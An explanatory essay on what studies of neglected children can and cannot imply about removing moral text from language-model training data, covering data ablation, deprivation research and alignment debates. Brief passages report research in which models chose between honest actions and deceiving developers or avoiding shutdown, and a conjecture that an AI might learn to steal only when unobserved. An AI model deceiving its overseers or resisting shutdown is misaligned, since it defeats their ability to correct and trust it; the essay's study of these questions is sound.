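# What child deprivation evidence can and cannot imply about AI training data for values

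## Neglected children and models with missing data: the two kinds of study

A deprivation study compares children or animals that grew up without some normal experience to others that had it. Data ablation is a rough counterpart in artificial intelligence. Researchers train a language model, the system behind a chatbot, with one kind of text removed, and compare it to a model trained on the full collection. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, reviewed decades of work on children raised in institutions and found that their greatest deficits were in social and emotional behaviour. Would a model trained without social or moral text have similar deficits?

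What child deprivation evidence can imply about AI training data depends partly on how well the two kinds of study match. The gap in experience comes about differently in each, and researchers often measure different things afterwards. A person finding a lost wallet that contains cash and the owner's address can serve as an example for both.

### How researchers study deprivation

Experimenters have deliberately deprived animals, closing one eye of a kitten or raising infant monkeys apart from their mothers. Nobody can randomly assign children to neglect or to family care, so most of the human evidence comes from natural experiments. *Do natural experiments have an important future* (Thapar and Rutter, 2019) uses that term for designs in which an event outside the researcher's control separates the experience being studied from the things that usually come with it.

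Neglect usually comes with other influences that are hard to separate from it. A neglected child shares genes, income and neighbourhood with the parents who neglect it, and if that child later pockets someone else's wallet, any of these might be the reason rather than the neglect. Adoption removes some of this overlap, because the people who raise the child are not the people who supplied its genes. The best-known study of this type compared children adopted from Romanian institutions with UK adoptees, whom *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* describes as having no history of deprivation. But children are not adopted at random. Healthier or livelier infants may leave an institution first, so the children who stayed longest may differ from the others in more than the length of their stay.

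Researchers can randomise which children leave an institution, as a team in Bucharest did when it assigned institutionalised children to foster care or to care as usual. This gives strong evidence about the benefit of leaving, but weaker evidence about the harm done in the months before assignment, because both groups lived through those months.

Deprivation also differs from abuse. Sheridan and McLaughlin (2014), in *Dimensions of Early Experience and Neural Development*, define deprivation as the absence of the cognitive and social input that a child of a given age would normally get, and threat as danger to the child's physical integrity. Neglect is a form of deprivation, and *Neglect and Neurodevelopment* describes it as maltreatment by omission. A girl who has never seen anyone hand in a lost wallet has missed an example to learn from, whereas a girl whose father hits her for handing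 one in has been abused and may well have learned not to do it again.

Sheridan and McLaughlin expect deprivation and threat to affect the brain by different routes, deprivation through the pruning of unused connections and threat through the circuits that learn fear. Carozza, Holmes and Astle (2022), in *Testing Deprivation and Threat*, found statistical support for treating them as separate dimensions in a large British cohort. But they overlap a great deal in actual childhoods. An infant in an institution with no attachment figure lacks expected input, and that lack also threatens the infant's survival, so Sheridan and McLaughlin count institutional rearing as high on both. Evidence from institutions therefore doesn't isolate the effects of omission, although people usually cite it as if it did.

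### How a language model is made

Text can go missing at several points in a model's training, and it matters which.

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain, its output is a probability distribution over the next token, given the tokens so far. Training nudges the parameters so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and parameters $\theta$, it lowers the quantity

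$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Given the fragment "she found a wallet on the bus and handed it to the", a trained model will probably rank "driver" high as the next word. It learned this from many sentences about what people do with lost property and what others think of them for it, not from a rule a programmer wrote about wallets. In the comparison with children, those sentences are the "experience" that an experimenter can withhold.

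Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this process. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its makers published the data and intermediate versions for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and academic documents.

Next came midtraining on 100 billion tokens of selected material. Much of it was mathematics, code and question answering, and the Olmo team deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning. The team then added a short stage on long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Here it means a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected,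 higher-quality data.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. If someone asks it what to do with a found wallet, it may give sensible advice, or it may write four more questions, as if the first came from a school worksheet.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Olmo team trained the model first on example conversations, then on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. For the 32-billion-parameter version, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

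Filtering moral text out of the pretraining data alone does not produce a model that has never been trained on moral text, because later training stages can reintroduce it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered both pretraining and midtraining data, then gave all their models the same post-training, which included 150,000 safety examples among some two million conversations. Their base models show the effects of the missing text. Post-training adds a fair amount of remedial instruction, which makes the study of the post-trained models a different experiment, and perhaps a closer match to a child who leaves an institution for a family.

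### Taking text out, and taking parts out

The FineWeb paper gives the clearest description of a data ablation. Penedo and colleagues trained models that differed only in their data, keeping the architecture, number of parameters and number of tokens the same. For each version of the data, they trained two models with different random samples of the text and different starting values, then averaged the scores to reduce the effect of luck in any single run.

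To apply this recipe to the wallet example, researchers would delete every document in which somebody finds lost property, train one model on what remains and a matching model on everything, and put the same questions to both. If the two models' scores differ by more than scores vary between repeated runs, the change in data caused the difference. Model studies are better than child studies for causal inference because researchers don't have to wait for a historical accident or worry about shared genes. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) describes how linguists already use this method, called "filtered pretraining", to see what a model can learn without particular sentence types.

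A data ablation that holds the token count fixed must replace the text it removes. Tice and colleagues did this by sampling again from the documents they had kept, so their filtered model saw some pages more than once. Strictly, such an ablation compares two different datasets of the same size, so the replacement text is part of the treatment.

Thorough ablations are also prohibitively expensive, because the full effect of a change in data shows only after training, as Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 models, each with 1.71 billion parameters, using an estimated 80,000 hours of processor time. Developers mostly experiment on models smaller than the one they mean to build, but Ettinger and colleagues warn that small models can score no better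 than chance on some tasks. If a small model fails a hard question about the wallet whether or not it was trained on the wallet stories, the experiment provides very little evidence about the stories' effect.

The word "ablation" is also used inconsistently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it for a small run in which half the data comes from an established mixture and half from a new source being tested, which measures the effect of adding text rather than removing it.

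An older sense of "ablation" causes worse confusion because it sounds like a claim about brains. In neuroscience, ablation means damaging tissue in a controlled way to see which abilities suffer. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the term's use for technical systems to Newell, who proposed removing components one at a time and watching how performance changed. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a trained network that recognised handwritten digits. They silenced a single unit by setting all its incoming connections to zero, then tested the network again.

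Disabling parts of a trained language model produces a system that was trained on every wallet story but has since lost some of its parts. The human counterpart is a patient after a stroke. A data ablation leaves the model's parts intact and changes what it learns from. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) makes the same distinction between the usual practice of retraining on an incomplete data set and its own method of disabling parts of a specially built model.

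*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) describes machine unlearning as removing targeted data or behaviours from a trained model without retraining from scratch. An unlearned model was still trained on the relevant data, and traces of it may survive elsewhere in the network, so the model is a poor stand-in for a child who never had the experience.

### Text left out and text put in

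The distinction between deprivation and abuse has a counterpart in training data. Omission means leaving text out, so that the data contain no stories about found wallets, no advice columns about them and no arguments over whether finders may keep them. Contamination means adding bad text, such as thousands of stories in which the finder keeps the cash, mocks the owner and prospers. A model that gives bad advice after contamination has learned what its data contained, but after omission the bad advice must come from somewhere else, which raises the question of its source.

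Tice and colleagues tested both cases in one experiment, using text about AI systems instead of text about wallets. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text. They filtered the data for another with a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents, covering general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent machines. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% extra synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each test question offered two actions, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. On one set of questions, the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%.

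The model trained on less text behaved better, which seems the opposite of what deprivation would cause. But the removed text included many fictional machine villains, and removing those is closer to removing a bad influence than to withholding care. The removed text was also about AI, not about how people should treat one another.

Ordinary web text mixes good examples with bad, and a filter that works by topic removes both. For example, removing every document that contains "lost wallet" removes stories about honest finders as well as stories about thieves. The model experiments therefore have a confounding problem similar to the one in studies of children in institutions, but the experimenter can separate the effects by filtering one kind of document at a time.

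### Four things a study of values may measure

"Values" here means dispositions to choose and act for the sake of something, not knowledge of what people approve of. Few tests measure these dispositions directly, so a study that reports on the values of a child or a model may have measured any of the following.

- Knowing the norms. The child or model can state that people expect a finder to return a wallet.
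- Judging cases. Given particulars, it can work out what the finder ought to do, including when the address is out of date or the finder has not eaten since yesterday.
- Being moved to act. The owner's loss counts with the finder as a reason, and would still count if nobody were watching and the cash were badly needed.
- Conduct. The wallet goes back, or it does not.

Psychologists have long drawn similar distinctions. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* sets out a four-component model that separates ethical sensitivity, judgement, intent and behaviour. Sensitivity is noticing that a situation has a moral side, and it overlaps with several items in the list above. Someone who finds a wallet on the pavement may know the norm about lost property but never connect it with the wallet. A test that opens with "Is it wrong to keep a lost wallet?" can't measure sensitivity,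 because the question already presents the situation as a moral one.

People often act against their own moral judgements, a pattern called the judgement-action gap. *Bridging the Divide* gives the example of students who cheat while believing that cheating is wrong. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes the correlation between moral judgement and moral action as positive but weak.

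The same gap is measurable in models. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) presented each of 248 scenarios to a model twice, in separate sessions. In one scenario, Dana has to record an emergency-room wait that was actually thirty-eight minutes. Unless the recorded wait is under thirty, the hospital will lose a bonus and Dana may lose their job. In one session, the model reads about Dana and judges which entry is right. In the other, it is given Dana's role and chooses an entry. If the model endorses the true figure as an observer but enters a false one as Dana, its choice contradicts its judgment, which a questionnaire alone would not detect.

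Being moved to act is the hardest of the four to define. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of skills for testing language models, gives moral motivation its own entry but defines it as consistency between a model's stated principles and its outputs, which is a pattern of conduct rather than a motive. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses a related problem, which Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem": a model may produce what looks like moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it. Children can do this too, as when they apologize without meaning it.

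Researchers can vary the circumstances and see which changes affect the conduct. If a finder returns a wallet when there is a camera overhead but keeps it when there is none, the camera explains the return. If the finder returns it either way, and does so faster when a photograph inside shows that the owner has small children, concern for the owner becomes the more plausible explanation. Reblitz-Richardson's design makes a similar comparison by pairing every scenario with a version that removes the pressure. A single multiple-choice score, from a child or a model, cannot support this kind of inference about motive.

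## The argument from deprived children to AI training data, premise by premise

People who liken language models to neglected children seldom spell out the reasoning. As an argument, it would run roughly like this:

1. Children deprived of normal social care develop impaired social and moral dispositions.
2. The missing social input causes the impairment.
3. So social input supplies part of what human values consist of.
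4. A model trained without comparable data lacks that part.
5. So the model will fail in a comparable way.

These five steps are a reconstruction. Several writers come close to one or two of them, but they argue for different conclusions.

*Feral Intelligence*, by the pseudonymous blogger echoesofvastness, compares training current models to raising a child in silence or shutting a puppy in a box. But the post objects to developers discouraging a model from talking about memory, purpose or autonomy, by giving such answers negative feedback or removing them from the training set. A child treated this way would have company but be scolded for raising certain subjects, which is different from neglect.

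Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) make a fuller case in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, arguing from good upbringing to good values. They propose rewriting a model's training text so that it reads as the experience of one persistent "I". An encyclopedia entry on forestry might become a conversation with a kind grandfather who explains how to manage a forest and teaches stewardship along the way. They would also order the text from simple to difficult and have it reflect chosen values from the first token onward. They expect a model trained this way to be harder to talk out of its values, because its knowledge and values would come from the same text. They report no experiments. They also warn against relying too much on the human analogy, but note that humans are the only example we have of aligning an organism with general intelligence.

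Aydin and colleagues' diagnosis fits badly with premise 4. A current model has plenty of text about social life, having trained on enormous numbers of conversations, arguments and advice columns. Aydin and colleagues say it lacks a part in that life, since they think people acquire empathy, trust and reciprocity by taking part in interactions, not by watching them. But their remedy is still text. In one of their sample dialogues, a grandfather recommends kindness and the "I" agrees, and the model would learn to predict those words as it predicts any others. It is unclear whether predicting a character called "I" counts as taking part. An experimenter could test whether the first person makes any difference by training one model on "I handed the wallet to the driver" and another on "she handed the wallet to the driver", with everything else the same.

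In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Gopnik starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals fit human goals. Gopnik argues that humans have always faced this problem with their children, and that carers solve it by passing on the values of earlier generations while also giving children a protected place to experiment and invent new values for new circumstances. Gopnik calls this skill "the intelligence of care". A father looking after a helpless infant has extended his own interests to include the infant's, rather than trading favours as equals do when they bargain.

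This does not imply that a model will go wrong if some text is missing. Gopnik is describing how carers succeed, and counts a child's ability to reject its parents' values as part of that success. Many AI developers would regard the same ability as a failure in a model. Gopnik also credits children's own sophisticated abilities with making the process work, such as theory of mind, which lets them work out what others believe, want and intend. Taking the comparison seriously therefore means asking what a model brings to its training, as well as what the training contains.

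### Whether social input supplies values or sets them off

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims about children. The second is less secure, because a bad institution can also harm a growing brain in ways that make anything harder to learn. Even if both are true, premise 3 doesn't follow, because something can cause a value without containing it.

A girl who hands in a wallet she found on the bus may be copying her mother, who once did the same in front of her. Or her mother may never have mentioned lost property, but years of reliable care may have allowed an inborn concern for other people to develop, and the girl's honesty may have grown out of that concern. A girl without such a mother might keep the wallet in both cases, but only the first mother's behaviour supplied the value in a form that someone could write down and add to a training set.

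Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued about this with Yudkowsky in a published chat. He began with a common story about how children learn not to steal. Their parents punish them for stealing, and they pick up some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", but most end up with at least some real aversion to stealing. Alexander asked why an AI system wouldn't do the same.

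Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who is deeply pessimistic about alignment, answered with an analogy. Some animals grow thicker fur when exposed to cold, but the information about how to build the fur is in the animal, not the weather. Such an animal needs more inborn machinery than one that grows thick fur regardless, because it also needs a cold sensor. Yudkowsky thinks moral upbringing works similarly, in that humans are born with something like a parts list and the right treatment in childhood gets the parts assembled into ordinary decency.

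This argument draws a rival conclusion from the evidence about children. Ordinary upbringing produces decent adults only because it works on children who have the right drives, meaning inborn sources of reward or aversion such as wanting company. A language model doesn't start with those drives, so giving it the data of a good upbringing will not be enough.

Yudkowsky's evidence for the parts list is mixed. He cites the Soviet Union's failure to raise a "New Soviet Human" by training children in particular ways, but this was not a controlled experiment, and Soviet adults lived under many other influences. He also cites the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. People do better at it when the rule concerns catching cheats than when it concerns only letters and numbers, and the usual explanation is an inborn readiness to detect cheating. That makes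 a completely blank slate less plausible, although detecting cheats is not the same as caring about their victims. Yudkowsky also mentions that children in fairly bad situations can still develop empathy, but adds that he hasn't seen very formal experiments on it.

Alexander suggested an explanation that requires much less inborn morality. A five-year-old who wants a cookie tries out two rules, "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught". Children that young are bad at predicting when they'll be caught, so the second rule keeps ending in punishment. The child settles on "never steal" and never goes back to check. Yudkowsky accepted that a child could learn some arbitrary rule this way, such as never pressing a red button, but found it implausible for stealing. If Alexander is right, this is also worrying for AI. Learning "never steal" would depend on being a poor judge of when anyone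 is watching, and an AI that judged this well from the start might settle on "don't steal if you'll get caught" instead.

### Necessary for a child, necessary for a model

The fur coat also shows why premise 5 doesn't follow from premise 3. If an animal grows a thick coat only when it is cold, then cold is necessary for that animal's coat. That doesn't make cold sufficient or necessary in other animals. A lizard left in the snow will not grow fur, and a sheep grows wool in a warm barn.

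Similarly, even if no child becomes honest about wallets without social care, a model trained on every kind of social text might not become honest about them, because the text might only teach honesty to a learner with a child's drives. A model trained without that text might still become honest by learning from other sources. Insurance forms, bus company rules and repair manuals all carry some information about what people own and what they do when they lose it, whereas an infant in a bare institution has no comparable second source.

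The rival argument has the same flaw when its conclusion is that data alone can't work. Children need drives to become decent, but it doesn't follow that every learner does. Yudkowsky gives other reasons to think AI training will go wrong, and they need to be judged separately. The evidence from children doesn't directly show how either data or drives work in a language model.

The word "comparable" in premise 4 is also ambiguous. Neglected children miss out mainly on having somebody come when they cry, play with them and comfort them, rather than on moral instruction. Aydin and colleagues themselves note that children may become decent without anyone telling them the rules. A filter that deletes moral essays or stories about lost wallets therefore withholds something rather different from what an institution withholds.

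### The missing cell

To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose researchers could score any learner from 0 to 100 on how reliably it returns wallets for the owner's sake, and that they got these results.

| Invented scores | Social input present | Social input absent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drives present | 80 | 30 |
| Drives absent | 70 | unknown |

The top row of the table covers children, with ordinary care on the left and severe neglect on the right. The bottom row covers language models, with the full training data on the left and filtered data on the right. Someone who argues from neglected children to filtered models is trying to infer the bottom-right cell from the other three.

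The obvious way is to subtract. Neglect costs a child 50 points, so filtering should cost a model 50 points, which leaves 20. This is right only if the effects of drives and input simply add up. To write that down, let $D$ be 1 if drives are present and 0 if not, and let $S$ be the same for social input:

$$\text{score} = b + dD + sS + iDS.$$

Here $b$ is the score with neither, $d$ and $s$ are the separate effects of drives and input, and $i$ is their interaction, the extra effect of having both together. The three known cells give

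$$b + d = 30,\qquad b + s = 70,\qquad b + d + s + i = 80.$$

Those three equations have four unknowns. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives $b - i = 20$, so the missing score is 20 if and only if the interaction is zero, and we can't tell from the three cells whether it is.

Here are two ways in which it might not be.

- Drives and input may partly substitute for each other. Drives alone get a learner to 30 and input alone gets it to 70, but together they reach only 80 because they do some of the same work. A learner with neither has nothing to build on and scores about 0. The interaction is then −20, and filtering costs the model 70 points, more than neglect costs a child.
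- Going without company may do harm because the child wants company. A neglected child keeps seeking comfort, doesn't get it, and adapts in ways that later make it hard to trust or care about anyone. A model with no such want has nothing to frustrate. It loses only the information in the missing text, and recovers most of that from the text that remains, so it scores about 65. The interaction is then +45, and filtering costs the model 5 points.

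The same three numbers are therefore compatible with a model that loses more from missing input than a neglected child does, and with one that loses hardly anything. Even the prediction under "no interaction" depends on the scale. If missing input leaves every learner with the same fraction of its score, instead of taking away the same number of points, the predicted score is three-eighths of 70, or about 26.

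Deprivation studies can only measure effects on children, so they can't show how a model trained on filtered data would score. Researchers can find that out with a data ablation, by training the filtered model and testing it. Estimating its score by subtracting an expected loss from the unfiltered model's score may get even the direction of the change wrong. When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI, their base model behaved better.

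Filling all four cells still wouldn't isolate the effect of drives, because children and language models also differ in their bodies, how they learn and how much they are exposed to. Any of these might explain a difference between the rows.

### Human development as a source of clues

Even if the scores of neglected children can't predict the scores of filtered models, human development may still be useful evidence about AI. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, argued in 2022 that it is among the best evidence available. They said that researchers who don't know how to make a mind care about something should first look for an existing mind that does. Turner's example was an old puzzle about how to build an AI system that wants diamonds. Theorists had approached it through idealised mathematical agents, although plenty of people already care about diamonds. Some real process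 made those people care, so there is a real explanation to find, whereas a speculative design may be impossible to build.

Critics replied that people's concern for one another may depend on conditions that advanced AI would break, such as roughly equal power. They pointed out that humans are not very considerate towards animals. Defenders answered that humans vary a great deal in how they treat animals, and that it would be useful to learn how some people come to care about creatures far weaker than themselves. They also compared human values to bird flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamics that keep birds up also work for much larger machines.

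This is a case for studying the mechanism, and Turner explicitly declined to extrapolate from the human outcome to AI. Turner allowed that humans might have special features without which they would develop quite different values, and thought this would be important to discover. For Turner and Pope, a deprivation study would be useful for working out which experiences and inborn rewards a value depends on, and their argument doesn't need premise 5.

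Alexander raised nearly the same idea with Yudkowsky, asking whether researchers could observe how evolution implemented human morality and build an AI system with the same design. Yudkowsky said no, at least for anything resembling current methods. By his rough estimate, the part of the human genome that wires the brain holds about 7.5 megabytes. Evolution found those instructions over a vast number of generations, and the brain they build then learns from childhood experience by its own methods. Neural network training has no such division, since one process adjusts a huge number of parameters to fit the data. Alexander realized that he had been treating evolution and childhood as a single stage of learning too.

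This is a strong objection to copying the inputs of a childhood and expecting the same result. It is weaker against Turner and Pope, who want to understand the process well enough to build a different version of it. Yudkowsky thinks he already understands why children learn "don't steal", and that this understanding doesn't solve his problems. Turner and Pope think the understanding is still missing and would be very valuable. They and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how much of the inherited machinery a designer could replace. Researchers such as Steven Byrnes are trying to work out what the social part of that machinery is.

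### Why values have no percentage from nature and nurture

The percentages reported in behaviour genetics do not measure how much of human values comes from genes and how much from experience. If they did, and the split were, for instance, 40% genes and 60% experience, the second figure might set a limit on what an AI system could get from data.

The numbers are heritabilities. The heritability of a trait is the share of the differences between people in some population that goes with genetic differences between them:

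$$h^2 = \frac{\text{variance due to genes}}{\text{total variance}}.$$

We can learn little about what builds a trait from its heritability. For example, the heritability of native language across the world is about zero, because children learn whatever language they hear. But the ability to speak depends heavily on human genes, since no other animal raised in the same homes learns to do it.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, used heritability to argue against shard theory, Turner and Pope's account of how values form. According to shard theory, human values are sets of learned habits of thought and action that particular situations activate. These values develop during a person's life from fairly crude reward circuits specified by genes. Miller objected that this was close to a blank-slate theory, citing a meta-analysis of twin studies that found an average heritability of 0.49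 across 17,804 traits. Miller put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and added that the heritability of many traits rises with age, which would be odd if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else.

Pope replied that he would have guessed that genes explain about half the variance in values anyway. He said shard theory is about how genes influence values and doesn't predict any particular heritability. He attributed heritability's rise with age to the reward circuits, which keep operating throughout life, so their influence has longer to accumulate. Another respondent noted that twin studies nearly always take place within one culture, so they can't detect effects that the culture has on everyone in it.

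In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that heritable personality and learned values fit together naturally. People differ genetically in what they find rewarding. As they change jobs, towns and friends, they try different ways of living and tend to keep those that suit them. Two adults can therefore have learned all their goals from experience and still differ largely because of their genes.

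Miller seems to be right that a theory of values needs a rich account of what is inborn, and Pope is right that a heritability figure doesn't refute a theory about learning. Miller himself says that behaviour genetics explains differences between people, not how a trait develops. An invented example shows why explaining differences can't replace explaining development. Suppose a child's honesty score is the strength of its social drives multiplied by the quality of its care, each rated from 0 to 10.

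- In Northtown, every child gets care of quality 8, and inherited drives range from 6 to 10. Scores run from 48 to 80, and heritability is 100%.
- In Southtown, every child has drives of strength 8, and care ranges from 6 to 10. Scores again run from 48 to 80, and heritability is 0%.

A child with drives of 8 and care of 8 scores 64 in either town. The question of how many of those points came from its genes has no answer, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Although heritability in Northtown is 100%, a Northtown child who got no care would score zero.

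The same goes for the invented table of children and models, where no single number expresses what drives contribute. With social input, drives add 10 points. Without it, they add 30 points if the missing score is 0 and subtract 35 if that score is 65.

Miller similarly argued that lungs grow properly only in air with the right mixture of gases, but that it would be peculiar to say they learn their structure from the air. This is also a problem for premise 3, because a child may need care to develop values, as a lung needs oxygen, without getting the structure of those values from that care.

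### How much care, and how much text

Twin and adoption studies tend to find that differences between ordinary homes have little lasting effect on adult personality. This doesn't contradict the evidence on neglect, and Byrnes explicitly excludes flagrant abuse and neglect from his claim that parents make little difference. Both may be true because there is a threshold of care that nearly every family meets. Care beyond it would change little, but a child who gets far less would suffer badly.

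Such a threshold can't be used to estimate how much moral text a model needs. Even if psychologists had established that children need at least three hours of responsive care a day, there would be no way to convert those hours into tokens. The effect of the care also depends partly on the child's state at the time. A carer comes when the child is frightened and wants somebody, whereas a paragraph in a training set doesn't arrive in response to any such need.

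The volume of moral text in a model's training data also doesn't show that the model has enough, or that it needed so much. If only 1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens available for training Olmo 3 dealt with right and wrong, that would be 59 billion tokens, far more than any child hears. A person reading one token a second, without sleeping, would need almost 1,900 years to get through them. To find a model's threshold, if it has one, researchers would have to train matched models on increasing amounts of moral text and see when the models' conduct stops changing.

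## What socially deprived children lack and what they keep

The argument from neglected children to AI models starts from the claim that children deprived of normal social care develop impaired social and moral dispositions. Much of the best evidence comes from Romania, where many infants spent their first months or years in bare state institutions. Two studies have followed some of these children, one into adolescence and the other into adulthood. Smaller studies in other countries measure things closer to values, such as whether a toddler helps somebody who has dropped a spoon and how a teenager judges an accident.

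### Two studies of Romanian children

The English and Romanian Adoptees study began after Romania's communist government fell in 1989 and British families started adopting children from Romanian institutions. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) describes 165 adoptees who reached the UK aged between two weeks and 43 months. Most had lived with too little food, very poor hygiene and hardly any individual attention. Their new families were mostly stable, supportive and fairly well off. Researchers assessed the children at ages 6, 11 and 15, and again in their early twenties.

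Twenty-one of the 165 had never lived in an institution and came straight from their own homes. The researchers grouped them with 46 others who had spent less than six months in one. The remaining 98 had spent more than six months, and most of the study's findings come from comparing them with 52 adoptees who had not been deprived. Sources disagree about where the 52 came from. Nelson and colleagues call them Romanian, but the study's own papers call them UK adoptees, and *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* says they were born in the UK and adopted there before the age of six months. Both groups had therefore been adopted, but they came from different countries.

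These children were not randomly assigned, but Thapar and Rutter point out that virtually no child left before the government fell, so the healthiest had little chance to leave first. The children had also entered at an average age of about ten days, which makes it unlikely that their parents gave them up because of an obvious handicap. How long a child stayed therefore depended largely on when the child was born. The groups still differed in some ways. About 33% of the children who stayed more than six months had a low birth weight, compared with 12% of the UK adoptees, and King's College London's *Deprivation in early childhood can affect mental health in adulthood* notes that the study can't control for smoking or drug use during pregnancy.

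The Bucharest Early Intervention Project dealt with this problem by randomising. The researchers recruited 136 children under 31 months old from all six of the city's institutions for young children, excluding those with recognisable genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. The institutions had about twelve children per carer, according to *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a systematic review. Foster care was barely available in Romania, so the team set up and paid for its own. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* (Wade, Zeanah and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team assigned the children by drawing names from a hat. Sixty-eight went to foster families and 68 got care as usual, which at first mostly meant staying in the institution. The team also recruited 72 Bucharest children who had always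 lived with their families.

Because the children were assigned to groups at random, a child's genes, temperament or exposure to alcohol before birth could not influence which group it joined. The groups could still differ by chance, but with 68 children in each, such differences should roughly even out. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (Niu, Buzzell and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant differences at the start in age, developmental level, height, weight or head size. If the children offered foster care later do better by more than chance would explain, the offer is the reason.

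Randomly assigning children to foster care or care as usual did not make either group comparable to the family-reared children. At age 12, about 40% of the care-as-usual children and 29% of the fostered ones were Roma, compared to 5% of the family-reared children, so the groups differed in background as well as in institutional care. The random assignment also can't show which part of foster care helped, because a foster home provides meals, conversation, toys and affection all at once.

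The researchers also didn't keep anyone in an institution for the sake of the experiment. Over the years, many care-as-usual children returned to their parents, were adopted, or moved to state foster care as it became available. The team still analyses every child in the group they were randomly assigned to at the start. This keeps the comparison fair, but probably makes the benefit of foster care look smaller than it was.

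### Attachment and friendliness to strangers

Attachment is a young child's tie to a particular carer, whom the child seeks out when hurt or frightened. Children with disorganised attachment have no reliable way of getting comfort from anybody. *Helping Institutionalised Children through a Trusting Relationship* cites a rate of 60% among children in institutions and 15–24% in comparison groups. In Bucharest, foster care made children's attachments more secure in early childhood.

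The later results are less clear. Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, asked 16-year-olds from the Bucharest project to make up stories from lists of words, including one about a maths test that goes badly. A story scored highly if the person in trouble turned to a parent or friend, got both comfort and practical help, and felt better. On a seven-point scale, where 4 means this pattern is just recognisable, family-reared adolescents averaged 4.15 and those who had lived in institutions averaged 3.69. The gap is about half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap considerably. Adolescents assigned to foster care averaged 3.79 and those assigned to care as usual 3.60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stories show what teenagers expect from other people, but not how they treat them.

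A more distinctive effect of institutions is indiscriminate friendliness. Nelson and colleagues trace the observation to Goldfarb, who in the 1940s and 50s described "over-friendliness" in institutionalised children who formed no deep ties with their adoptive parents. *Disinhibited Attachment Disorder in UK Adopted Children During Middle Childhood* (Kay, Green and Sharma, 2016) traces the modern diagnosis to a small study of British orphanages that discouraged staff from getting close to individual children. Some of those children were clingy and sociable with everybody, including strangers, while others were withdrawn and unresponsive.

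Researchers can test for this friendliness directly. In a version of the "Stranger at the Door" procedure described in *Assessment of attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, the child and carer answer the door together to a woman the child has never met. She gives her name, asks the child to come along and holds out her hand. The carer gives no sign of whether the child should go. If the child goes, the child and the woman walk about 50 metres from the house and come back. Observers record whether the child looks back at the carer, clings to the carer or seems anxious.

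In the adoptees study, researchers asked parents whether their child was too friendly with strangers, intrusive, or unaware of social boundaries. These problems remained more common among adoptees who had spent over six months in institutions than among the UK adoptees through to their early twenties, despite many years in caring families.

This is a serious problem, but "indifference to people" describes it poorly. A boy who walks off with a stranger may want company as much as any other boy, but he doesn't show the usual caution or treat people he knows differently from strangers. Early deprivation also doesn't seem to rule out close relationships later. As young adults, 68% of the adoptees who had spent more than six months in an institution rated their relationship with their adoptive parents as good, compared with 50% of the UK adoptees. The difference may be due to chance, but we wouldn't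 expect it if deprivation had left most of them unable to form ties.

### Callousness and its doubtful cause

Callous-unemotional traits come closer to what people mean by a lack of values. Psychologists use the term for low levels of guilt, remorse, empathy and concern for others. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 studies of people who had lived in institutions, residential homes, foster care or court-arranged care with relatives. On average, they scored higher on these traits than published norms for the general population.

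Pasalich and colleagues are cautious about whether being in care causes callousness. The studies generally didn't measure the trait before children entered care, and many of the children had been abused by then. Most studies also didn't separate callousness from aggression and rule-breaking in general. Causation may also run the other way, since a child who seems cold and hostile can exhaust a foster family and be moved again. If care produced callousness, longer stays should go with higher scores, but the two studies that examined time in care found no significant link. A study of young Canadian women who had been in foster care found that parental neglect predicted low levels of psychopathic traits.

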